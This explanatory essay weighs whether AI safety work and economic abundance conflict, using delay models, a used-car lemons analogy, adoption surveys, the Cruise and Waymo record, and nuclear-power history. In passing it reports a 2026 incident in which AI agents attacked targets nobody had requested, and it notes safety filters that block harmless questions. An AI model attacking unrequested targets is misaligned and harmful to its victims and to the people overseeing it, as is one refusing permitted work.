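# The argument that AI safety and abundance are compatible

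## What does it mean to say that AI safety and abundance are compatible?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the research, testing, engineering and regulation meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. Abundance is AI optimists' word for the future they want, in which goods, energy, medicine and knowledge are much cheaper and more plentiful. Optimists have often said that safety work slows progress toward that future. Since 2023, many safety advocates have answered by appealing to the same goal. Their growth-based arguments for safety hold that a safety measure can be worth adopting because it brings cures and economic growth sooner, or because it prevents an accident that would delay them.

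"Compatible" can mean more than one thing. In the weakest sense, a society could eventually have both safe AI and abundance, which few people deny. In the strongest sense, safety requires no sacrifice, because every safety measure also speeds up progress. Most of the serious arguments are for a position in between, that safety takes time or money but its benefits outweigh what it takes.

### The cost of delay

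About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical causes. If advanced AI could cure these conditions, each day that caution delays it would also lead to deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers when people should launch an AI far more capable than themselves. He compares the launch to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The surgery may kill the patient immediately, but the disease will kill the patient without it.

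Bostrom puts the average living person's remaining life expectancy at about 40 years. If medicine under a superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then yields (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure; if the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

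That calculation compares launching now with never launching, a choice hardly anyone faces. In Bostrom's later models, safety researchers can reduce the risk during a delay. In the simplest model, one person in 40 dies each year, so another year of waiting is worthwhile roughly when it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than a fortieth of its current value. If the risk starts at 20%, it would have to fall by about two percentage points in that year. The best delay is usually less than ten years. When Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. So even this version of the optimist claim allows for caution, if it is brief and well timed.

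*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today, and when Bostrom posted it to an online forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Others make the case without a model. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) defends faster development for the quicker medical advances, greater prosperity and wider variety of products it would bring to billions of living people. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, build on the same idea. They include the "e/acc" movement and Marc Andreessen, who wrote the best-known manifesto on the subject.

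People who worry about AI also see large potential benefits in it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he also expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions a father who died of a disease a few years before medicine could cure it. Rudolf and Florence, two writers sympathetic to AI safety, call it a moral tragedy that more than 50 million people a year die against their will. They explain that their own side has said so little about AI's benefits because those who expected extinction concentrated on preventing it, and those who worked on policy avoided talking about radical futures for fear of looking strange.

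### Berger and Oehlsen's reply

The fullest single answer is *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, an essay by two grantmakers, Berger and Oehlsen. Alexander Berger is chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, according to Stanford PACS. The organisation funds both faster science and AI safety, so the essay is partly a defence of how it spends its money.

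Berger and Oehlsen accept most of what the optimists believe about growth. They cite an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that a dollar of research and development returns about $14 to society. They reply that safety is part of the effort to achieve that growth, and they give four reasons.

One argument is that safety is a kind of progress. Its proponents borrow the point from Jason Crawford, a writer in the progress studies movement, who holds that a safer technology is a better one, just as a faster or cheaper one is. They add the example of the Moon landing, where bringing the astronauts home was as much an engineering feat as getting them there. The point is fair but settles little, because somebody still has to decide how much safety to give up for speed, or speed for safety, even if both are dimensions of progress.

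Their next two reasons concern accidents of very different sizes. A large enough catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, would end the prospect of abundance. A much smaller accident could make an industry lose its social licence, the public tolerance it needs to operate without heavy restriction. Their example is the backlash that followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

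The last reason is that work on safety often improves the product, as it has in self-driving cars, and better technology sometimes makes new safety methods possible. For instance, cheap, fast genetic sequencing has made it feasible to search wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens.

Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge counterexamples to their argument. They think regulators have restricted nuclear power too much. Ethics boards for research on human subjects were created after real abuses, but they now delay harmless studies for months. American environmental review began in 1970 as a response to pollution and now often delays clean energy projects. In each case, people adopted a safety measure for a good reason, and it later slowed something valuable. Optimists fear the same will happen with AI.

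Berger and Oehlsen do more damage to the case when they admit that companies underinvest in preventing catastrophe, because the benefit spreads to everyone while the firm pays. No single company had a reason to stop making the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer, and AI companies now neglect the security of their own systems because the work takes researchers away from improving capabilities. Berger told Smith in the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that safety organisations such as Redwood Research would not exist without donors. This is in tension with the argument from spillover, because if safety work reliably made products better, companies would pay for it out of self-interest and philanthropists could spend their money elsewhere. Most likely, some safety work pays for itself, and donors and governments are left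 to fund the rest.

### Five claims under one slogan

People who say that AI safety and abundance are compatible may be making any of five claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

Some mean that individuals and firms will use AI more if they trust it to be safe. This assumes that they are held back by distrust, rather than by price or having no use for it. It also depends on what people believe about safety, which a company can change through advertising without making its system safer. The argument that safety prevents a backlash depends instead on real accidents and how politicians respond to them. A firm that wins trust it has not earned may make the backlash worse.

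Engineers more often mean that safety improves the product. They ask whether alignment, which means making a system do what its developers and users intend, leaves it more or less capable. They call the capability, money or time lost to this work an "alignment tax", which is negative when the work makes the system better. A separate idea is that people can build standalone safety technologies, such as vaccines, secure software or pathogen detectors. Vitalik Buterin's programme of "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, is based on this idea. Such tools could succeed even if AI models stayed hard to control.

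Finally, some mean that safety helps win a race, but they disagree about which race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a race among companies. Recruits who join Anthropic for one of its safety practices tell the firms they turned down, and those firms then take an interest in the same practice. Amodei adds that this "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. An official who says that safer AI will help the United States outcompete China is talking about a race between countries, and evidence about recruitment at AI companies will not support that claim.

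### Reliability and catastrophic risk

All five claims are also ambiguous because "safe" can refer to a system's reliability or to its catastrophic risk. Reliability is how consistently the system does what its user wants. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm, either because someone misuses the system or because the people in charge lose control of it.

With a self-driving car, reliability and safety are closely linked, since the customer is sitting inside and a crash is bad for business. A general-purpose AI model can be reliable without being safe. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out that a perfectly obedient but extremely powerful system could do enormous damage in the hands of a dictator or of a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which sought weapons to kill nearly all of humanity. Greater reliability makes the model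 more dangerous when it has such a user. Safety measures can also fail to benefit the customer. A filter that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen does nothing for someone who wants a spreadsheet, and it may annoy a biologist whose harmless question it blocks.

Unreliability and catastrophic risk overlap where a system acts against its instructions. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that more capable agents with the same fault could cause a catastrophe. In that case, work on reliability would reduce both dangers. The overlap still has to be shown for each measure. A survey in which businesses say they want dependable AI is evidence that they value reliability, but it may be no evidence of whether they would pay to prevent a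 pandemic.

### When a safety measure pays for itself

A growth-based argument has to meet a condition that a line of arithmetic can express. A safety measure pays if

(fall in the probability of an accident) × (benefits that the accident would cost) > (cost of the measure).

Suppose that an accident would set AI back by ten years, through public anger and hasty laws, and that a round of testing would reduce the chance of the accident by five percentage points. On average, the testing would save 0.05 × 10 years, or six months, of progress, so it is worth up to six months of delay. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The calculation also treats a year lost now as equal to a year lost later, and it counts only the delay to AI's benefits.

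The same stake of ten years can help us judge real proposals. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. If the entire field were held up for that long, the delay would need to cut the chance of the accident by a little over one percentage point to be worthwhile. One company's delay sets the world back much less because its rivals carry on, but for the same reason it probably reduces the risk by less.

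Amodei believes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If an accident would lose ten years of progress, as in the illustration, a delay of that length is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 10 to 20 percentage points. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. With only ten years of progress at stake, a delay of more than ten years could never be worthwhile, even if it cut the risk from 100% to zero. Justifying a very long slowdown therefore requires counting something other than lost progress.

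*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from the $10 million at which American agencies commonly value a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. In Jones's baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing it. Most of the cases Jones tries justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. Like Bostrom, Jones counts the interests of people now alive, but Bostrom asks how long to wait, while Jones assumes that AI goes ahead and asks how much money to spend. The optimists' complaint about delay largely doesn't apply to safety measures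 that take money but no extra time.

If the accident is extinction, the middle term of the condition is larger still, because it includes every future benefit. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) therefore argues that developers should go slowly until the risk is negligible, and suggests a level such as 0.001% per century. This is still an argument about benefits, but it is no longer like the six-month example.

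The fall in the probability of catastrophe is the hardest term to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The policy is worthwhile if a catastrophe would destroy more than about a fifth of that value (13% divided by the 67-point fall in risk), which an irreversible loss of human control surely would. However, the 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

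A delay may also remove no risk. Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, asks when an extra year of science stops being worthwhile because it brings forward a more dangerous period. On Clancy's scale, a year of science is worth 331 if no such period is coming. If the period is about to begin and a pause would postpone it, an added risk of 0.132% a year is enough to reduce that value to zero. If the period has already begun, the year is still worth 251 at the same risk, and a pause only forgoes the benefits.

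## Does distrust hold back the use of AI?

The claim that people would use AI more if they trusted it is the easiest of the growth-based arguments to check, because pollsters and statistical agencies regularly ask people and firms why they don't use AI.

Anthony Aguirre told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the "primary barrier" to AI's use in the economy is that people don't trust it. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In his testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he dismisses the tension between safety and productivity as an industry talking point. He wants developers to build tools for particular purposes, such as mathematics or keeping a calendar, and wants an independent body to test them before they go on sale.

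Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) apply the argument to emerging economies in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, whose spread they credit to robust security and the backing of established institutions. Kenya's central bank did require customers' deposits to be held in trust at commercial banks, but it let M-PESA start in 2007, years before the country had regulations for mobile money. An accelerationist could therefore cite the same case as a success for permissionless innovation, which means allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms after they appear.

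Wiaterek and her colleagues also concede that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. More safety can't do much to raise it, though it may keep an accident from destroying it. Their case is stronger on the direct cost of insecurity. A 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of a year's GDP. Their figure for Africa is unreliable, because they put the cost of cybercrime in 2021 at both $4.12 billion and 10% of GDP, when the continent's GDP was well over $2 trillion. *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025), the conference version of the argument, calls the trade-off between safety and development a "false dichotomy".

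Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, made a similar claim about the company's customers at a Wired event in December 2025. She said that nobody asks for a less safe product, and that companies prefer models that invent fewer facts and produce less harmful content. She has an obvious interest in saying so, and her examples are mostly about reliability rather than catastrophic risk.

### The market for lemons

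The economist George Akerlof supplied the theory behind these claims in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper on used cars. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Sellers know whether their cars are good and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits the average car. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and in the extreme case nobody trades.

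Suppose 100 developers each have one AI system to sell to a hospital, and half the systems are safe. A safe system is worth $100,000 to a hospital and costs $80,000 to build. An unsafe one does the same work but has a 6% chance of an accident that would cost the hospital $1 million, so it is worth $40,000 on average. It costs $30,000 to build.

If hospitals could tell the two apart, they would buy both at different prices. Each safe sale would create a gain of $20,000 and each unsafe sale a gain of $10,000, or $1.5 million in all. If they can't tell, they will pay at most the average value:

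0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $40,000 = $70,000.

A developer of safe systems would lose $10,000 on every sale at that price, so it leaves the market. Hospitals realise that only unsafe systems remain and pay no more than $40,000. The total gain falls by two thirds, to $500,000, even though every hospital wanted a safe system and was willing to pay what it cost to build.

Distrust makes the market collapse only when bad products are common enough. If a share s of systems is safe, buyers will pay up to $40,000 + s × $60,000, which covers the $80,000 cost of a safe system as long as s is at least two thirds.

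Certification can bring safe systems back to the market. If a test identifies every safe system, hospitals will pay up to $100,000 for a certified one, and developers of safe systems will return as long as the test costs them less than $20,000. The test doesn't have to be perfect. If one in ten unsafe systems also passes, a certified system is still worth about $94,500, which leaves about $14,500 to pay for testing. But if half of the unsafe systems pass, a certified system is worth only $80,000, which leaves nothing to pay for testing, so certification doesn't help.

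Insurance works differently because the buyer no longer needs to know which systems are safe. Suppose a developer promises to pay for any accident. The promise costs the developer of a safe system nothing and the developer of an unsafe one $60,000 on average. Hospitals will pay $100,000 to any developer who makes this promise, which restores the whole $1.5 million gain. An insurer can guarantee the promised payments and charge riskier developers more.

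The model fits rare and severe failures better than common ones, because ordinary use seldom reveals them. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal precedents every day soon finds out whether it invents them. The model also assumes that the buyer suffers the accident. If the $1 million loss fell on strangers, a hospital would value both systems at $100,000, and developers who built the unsafe one for $30,000 could undercut the safe developers even if buyers knew which system was safe. Pathogen filters protect strangers, so the lemons argument gives companies little reason to build them.

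### Why people and firms stay away

If distrust were the main barrier, people who don't use AI should give it as a reason. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and asked the 2,502 who don't use chatbots to rate five possible reasons as a major reason, a minor reason or no reason. The five included "I'm not interested in using them" and "I don't trust them to give accurate information". Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in the same month. In *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp reports the reasons given by those who never use the AI tools their employers provide.

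The largest survey of firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered detailed questions on AI that the bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. The response rate was only about 10%. Firms without plans to use AI had to say why, and could choose several reasons. The most detailed recent breakdown of these reasons covers one state, North Carolina. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* finds that 63% of the state's firms without plans to use AI think it does not apply to their business. Another 13% think the technology is not mature enough, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* and its companion summary. The state's rates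 of AI use are within about a percentage point of the national rates.

In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analyse answers from around 6,000 firms in 12 countries. They asked why firms don't use AI or don't use it more, so their respondents include firms that already use it moderately.

| Survey | Who answered | No use for it or no interest | Privacy, security or ethics | Doubts about the results or the technology |
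|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults who don't use chatbots (major reasons) | 60% | 54% (privacy) | 45% |
| Kemp | US employees who don't use the AI available at work | 39% | 43% (privacy, security and compliance); 43% (ethics) | – |
| Smith and North Carolina Department of Commerce | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | 63% | 22% | 13% |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro area firms that use AI moderately, rarely or never | 16% | 19% | 13% |

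American firms cite lack of a use far more often than distrust. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* also finds that businesses most often cite a lack of need or skills, although the minority with ethical concerns rate these concerns as the most serious barrier. Firms in the euro area most often cite a shortage of skills (25%). Individuals are more wary than firms. In Pew's figures, they cite privacy almost as often as lack of interest. In Gallup's survey, employees mention ethics and data security slightly more often than a lack of usefulness, but habit is a more common reason than either, with 46% of non-users preferring to keep working the way they do now.

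So Aguirre overstates the case by calling distrust the "primary barrier", but it is a real barrier. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and 45% of those give inaccuracy as a major reason, so inaccuracy deters nearly a quarter of all adults to some degree. Better safety would probably not win them all over, because most non-users also lack interest, and only 20% of non-users think it at least somewhat likely that they will use a chatbot within a year. On the other hand, firms' survey answers may understate distrust, because a firm that tried AI and found it unreliable might tick "not applicable".

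The reasons also don't match the work AI safety researchers do. A person worried about personal data wants better rules for handling it, and research on keeping AI under human control won't provide them. None of the five reasons Pew offered concerns mass harm. These surveys can support spending on accuracy and privacy, but they contain almost no evidence about catastrophic risk.

Distrust may matter more as AI finds more uses. When the Census Bureau first asked firms why they had no plans for AI, in the winter of 2023–24, 81% nationally thought it did not apply to them and about 7% cited privacy or security. In newer figures for North Carolina, 63% thought it did not apply and 22% cited privacy or security. The comparison is rough, because it sets one state against the country and the bureau has changed some of its wording, but it is consistent with a gradual decline in the number of firms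 that have no use for AI.

### Use has grown without trust

Trends over time are harder to reconcile with the argument. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. Pew changed its question slightly between the two surveys, but rewording is unlikely to explain a 16-point rise. In both years, 59% answered "not too much" or "none" when Pew asked how much confidence they had that American companies would handle AI responsibly.

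Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults in March, shows the same pattern. In the poll, 76% said they think they can trust AI-generated information "only some of the time" or "hardly ever", about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

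The people who use AI most are often among its critics. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society, yet most of them use chatbots. Women view AI more negatively than men, but they have closed an 11-point gap in chatbot use in two years. Men still use chatbots more often. Among euro area firms, those in information technology and research use AI most intensively and also report the most distrust of its results of any sector, at 23%. Some distrust evidently comes from experience with AI and doesn't stop people from using it.

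The most likely explanation is that much of this use requires little trust. Looking something up with a chatbot can be free, and a careful user can check the answer. Someone who trusts AI "only some of the time" may have an accurate view of it. Employers and software companies have also put AI into tools people already used.

These trends show that AI can be widely adopted before people trust it, though distrust may still have slowed its use. AI systems became much more capable over the same period, which would increase their use even if distrust were holding some people back, and nobody can observe how fast use would have grown if people had trusted AI more. Businesses also adopted AI quickly, at least until late 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the share of American businesses using AI grew by 68% in the year before the Census Bureau revised its question in late 2025. Under the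 new wording, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

### When mistakes are expensive

The claim that distrust holds back AI is easier to defend for uses where errors can do serious harm. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had earlier catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave outside the laboratory.

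Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the medical software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it could partly rely on that doctor's diagnosis.

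This is close to Akerlof's problem. The hospitals could not tell a good tool from a bad one, and the seller's own test did not help them. But they used the tool anyway, so the harm came from too much trust. The case is a good argument for independent testing, but it does not show distrust preventing adoption.

Other evidence fits the idea that distrust grows with the stakes. A lawyer named Bloch told Fortune (2026) that even AI tools built for legal research make things up, and worried that judges would punish lawyers who cite invented cases. Among euro area firms that use little or no AI, 19% of publicly listed firms cite distrust of its results, compared with 1% of venture-backed firms. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a visible error does more damage to a listed company.

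Individuals are less consistent. Pew and Quinnipiac both find that a fifth of American adults use chatbots for medical advice, but consulting AI is different from letting it decide. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 3% said they would rely on the tool alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% would want both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes this as a sign of distrust. Wanting both can also be sensible, since a second reader may catch different mistakes. Either way, most patients would not accept a machine working by itself even after it had proved more accurate, so the economic gain from removing the human would come later than the safety evidence.

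Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulators enforce many of the limits on high-stakes AI, and consider it a credible worry that existing rules are already too onerous. If so, slow adoption in medicine has two possible causes with opposite remedies. Better testing would help if hospitals hesitate because they can't judge the tools, but would do less if they are waiting for paperwork on tools they already trust.

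### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving taxis allow a closer test because two companies offered nearly the same service in the same city. In August 2023, California regulators allowed Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety, saying Cruise had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging.

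Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country within days. By the end of the year, it had recalled 950 vehicles and dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive had resigned. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

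Waymo kept its permits and grew from about 10,000 rides a week in the middle of 2023 to more than 250,000 by April 2025 and around 400,000 by early 2026. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with no human at the wheel. Waymo itself calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places, and about 80% fewer causing any injury. Outsiders can check the underlying numbers, because American carmakers have to report such crashes to the federal government. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

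Safety advocates can fairly cite this case, since the company with the better record won the market and its rival, Cruise, lost more than $10 billion. Concealment probably did Cruise as much damage as the crash, since the regulator's complaint was partly about honesty. But Cruise failed because a regulator stopped its cars and its owner then lost patience with the cost, not because passengers avoided it. The case is therefore better evidence for the argument about social licence than for the idea that customers avoid unsafe products.

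Encouragingly, the case of Waymo and Cruise also departs from the lemons model, because permits and public crash reports made it possible for passengers and officials to tell the two companies apart. Otherwise, Cruise's accident should have hurt Waymo badly too. But Waymo's safety took time and money. Google began the project in 2009, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the two decades that self-driving cars have taken to the need for caution at each stage of testing on real roads. Waymo could afford to wait because it had a very rich parent company, so money is another possible explanation for its success.

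Even this record is too short to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers. About 1.26 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so human drivers would cause roughly 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death before a statistician could be 95% confident that it kills fewer people than human drivers. The rarer and worse an accident is, the longer it takes to build a record that demonstrates safety, and there is no record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

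### Testing and insurance

Aguirre's proposal for independent tests before sale makes most sense for tools with a narrow purpose. An examiner can check a sepsis tool against patients whose outcomes are known, and the failure of Epic's tool shows why the seller should not do the testing. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of situations to check. In terms of the hospital example, the danger is that too many unsafe models pass. Buyers may also want assurance from within their own organisations. In Gallup's survey, 68% of employees who strongly agree that their organisation has clear AI policies use AI frequently, compared with 47% of the rest. Employers that are keener on AI may simply write more policies, but a rule about who answers for mistakes is an easy way to provide some assurance.

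Insurers also face a lemons problem, because they know little more than buyers about which systems are risky. In 2025 some American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. If exclusions spread, cautious firms will have a reason to delay using AI, and developers that can prove their systems are safe will have a selling point. Insurers could then charge less to cover systems that pass good tests, as the model predicts.

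They can do this only for losses that somebody can pay. Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. If the developer and its insurer have $50 billion between them, their expected payment is at most $5 million. The insurance premium would reflect a twentieth of the expected loss, and everyone else would bear the rest.

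## Did accidents stall nuclear power, and could one stall AI?

Cruise lost its permits and then its business after a single crash. Berger and Oehlsen worry that an accident could do the same to AI as a whole, and they cite nuclear power, as most people who make this argument do. In 1973 President Nixon predicted that reactors would generate half of America's electricity by 2000, the historian Daniel Pope writes in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. A reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, and another reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. By 2000, reactors generated about a fifth of America's electricity.

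Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, a March 2025 essay, applies this history to AI. A large accident, perhaps a cyberattack or a biological weapon, would enrage a public already more worried than excited about AI. Politicians would respond with heavy rules that slow drug discovery and economic growth, and China could overtake the United States. The essay proposes deliberately light remedies. The government should keep the experts at its AI Safety Institute, who faced dismissal at the time. It should also test the most advanced models, collect AI incident reports in one place, and agree with companies in advance on how to handle a crisis.

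Measures this cheap are worth having even if they prevent few accidents, as long as an accident would greatly set back progress. The evidence for such setbacks comes from nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported expanding it in the early 1970s, but nearly two thirds opposed expansion by 1984. The essay links Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, according to the essay, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants.

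### Where the 72% comes from

Both percentages probably come from *Splitting Atoms*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2011). Using data on 123 countries from 1965 to 2000, Fuhrmann found that major accidents substantially reduce the probability that a country builds a reactor, especially if it is a democracy or has no nuclear plants yet. That probability can fall much more than the total number of reactors built. If ten small countries give up their plans while France goes on building, the average probability falls sharply, but the world may build almost as many reactors as before.

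In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Zsuzsanna Csereklyei (2013) studied how much nuclear generating capacity 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. Her estimate of Three Mile Island's worldwide effect is −0.02 (p = 0.92), which is indistinguishable from zero. Her estimate for Chernobyl is −0.82. Because she measures capacity in logarithms, that corresponds to a fall of about 56%, or about 42% when she allows for a general downward trend. These numbers are rough because she let each accident's effect last for whatever period best fitted each country's record, and for some countries this method implies that Three Mile Island caused a building boom.

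She reports an enormous negative effect of Three Mile Island when she analyzes the United States alone. But the variable behind this estimate marks every year from 1979 to 2009, when American utilities started building almost no plants. The regression would produce much the same result if something else had stopped construction at about that time. Her data also leave out plants that utilities abandoned half-built, where the accident probably did the most harm.

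### American orders collapsed first

After Three Mile Island, the United States started no new nuclear projects for about 30 years, but it continued to license plants. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 51 new full-power licences between 1980 and 1996. Yet people often say that no American nuclear plant opened for 30 years after the accident, and Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, write that the country issued no licences for new plants in that time.

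| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences | Operable reactors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 143 | 16 | 41 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 17 | 70 |
| 1979–84 | 0 | 60 | 19 | 87 |
| 1985–96 | 0 | 11 | 32 | 109 |

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, the last year with any orders. They cancelled about nine a year in the four years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and about ten a year from 1979 through 1984. Reactors already under construction kept opening, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% in 1979 to 19% in 1990, when the country had a record 112 operable reactors.

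Poberejsky and Gex make the best case that the accident was nevertheless decisive. Utilities abandoned only three reactors in mid-construction before 1979, but 32 between 1980 and 1984. Cancelling a half-built reactor costs far more than cancelling a planned one, so this was a large change even though the total number of cancellations per year stayed similar. The two economists also built a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mixture of other countries that tracked America's reactor numbers before the accident. The real United States has about 200 fewer reactors than this mixture.

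That estimate is hard to believe. Adding 200 reactors to the 104 that were operable in 2003 gives 304, more than the 259 that Americans had ever ordered. The method assumes that the United States would have kept resembling the mixture without the accident. But new orders had nearly stopped by 1975, and because a reactor took at least five years to build, the drop would hardly have shown in the number of finished plants by 1979. Even if the accident caused every later cancellation, the loss would be 71 reactors.

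### Why utilities stopped ordering

Slower growth in electricity demand is the simplest explanation for nuclear power's stall. Koomey and Nate Hultman show in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and by about 3% a year from the late 1970s. Demand nearly doubles in ten years at 7% but rises by only about a third at 3%, so a utility that had planned for the faster growth would find that almost two thirds of the extra demand never came. American utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. In 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed above 30% until at least 1984.

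Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, too late to explain the collapse of orders in 1975, but they may explain why so many utilities gave up on half-built plants. If a plant takes ten years to finish, a dollar borrowed at the start becomes a debt of $2 at 7% interest and $4 at 15%. Csereklyei found no statistically significant effect of interest rates or inflation on construction, although she had complete data for only a few countries.

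Construction costs were also climbing before the accident. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared reactor costs in seven countries and found that the American cost per unit of capacity roughly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Even Jack Devanney, a strong supporter of nuclear power, thinks the American industry was dead before Three Mile Island, because most new plants were uneconomic by 1975, as he writes in *The Anti Nukes Scuppered Nuclear*. Some companies began building with as little as 10% of the design complete. In the Pacific Northwest, a group of public utilities started five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the original estimate. The group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983.

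The hardest question to settle is how much of the cost came from regulation. Rules had tightened well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) questions whether Three Mile Island was the real turning point, and finds that plants became safer once the industry lost its favorable treatment in Washington. The accident then brought stricter rules, which were most expensive for plants already partly built. Koomey and Hultman think this raised costs and caused delays, but they can't say how much.

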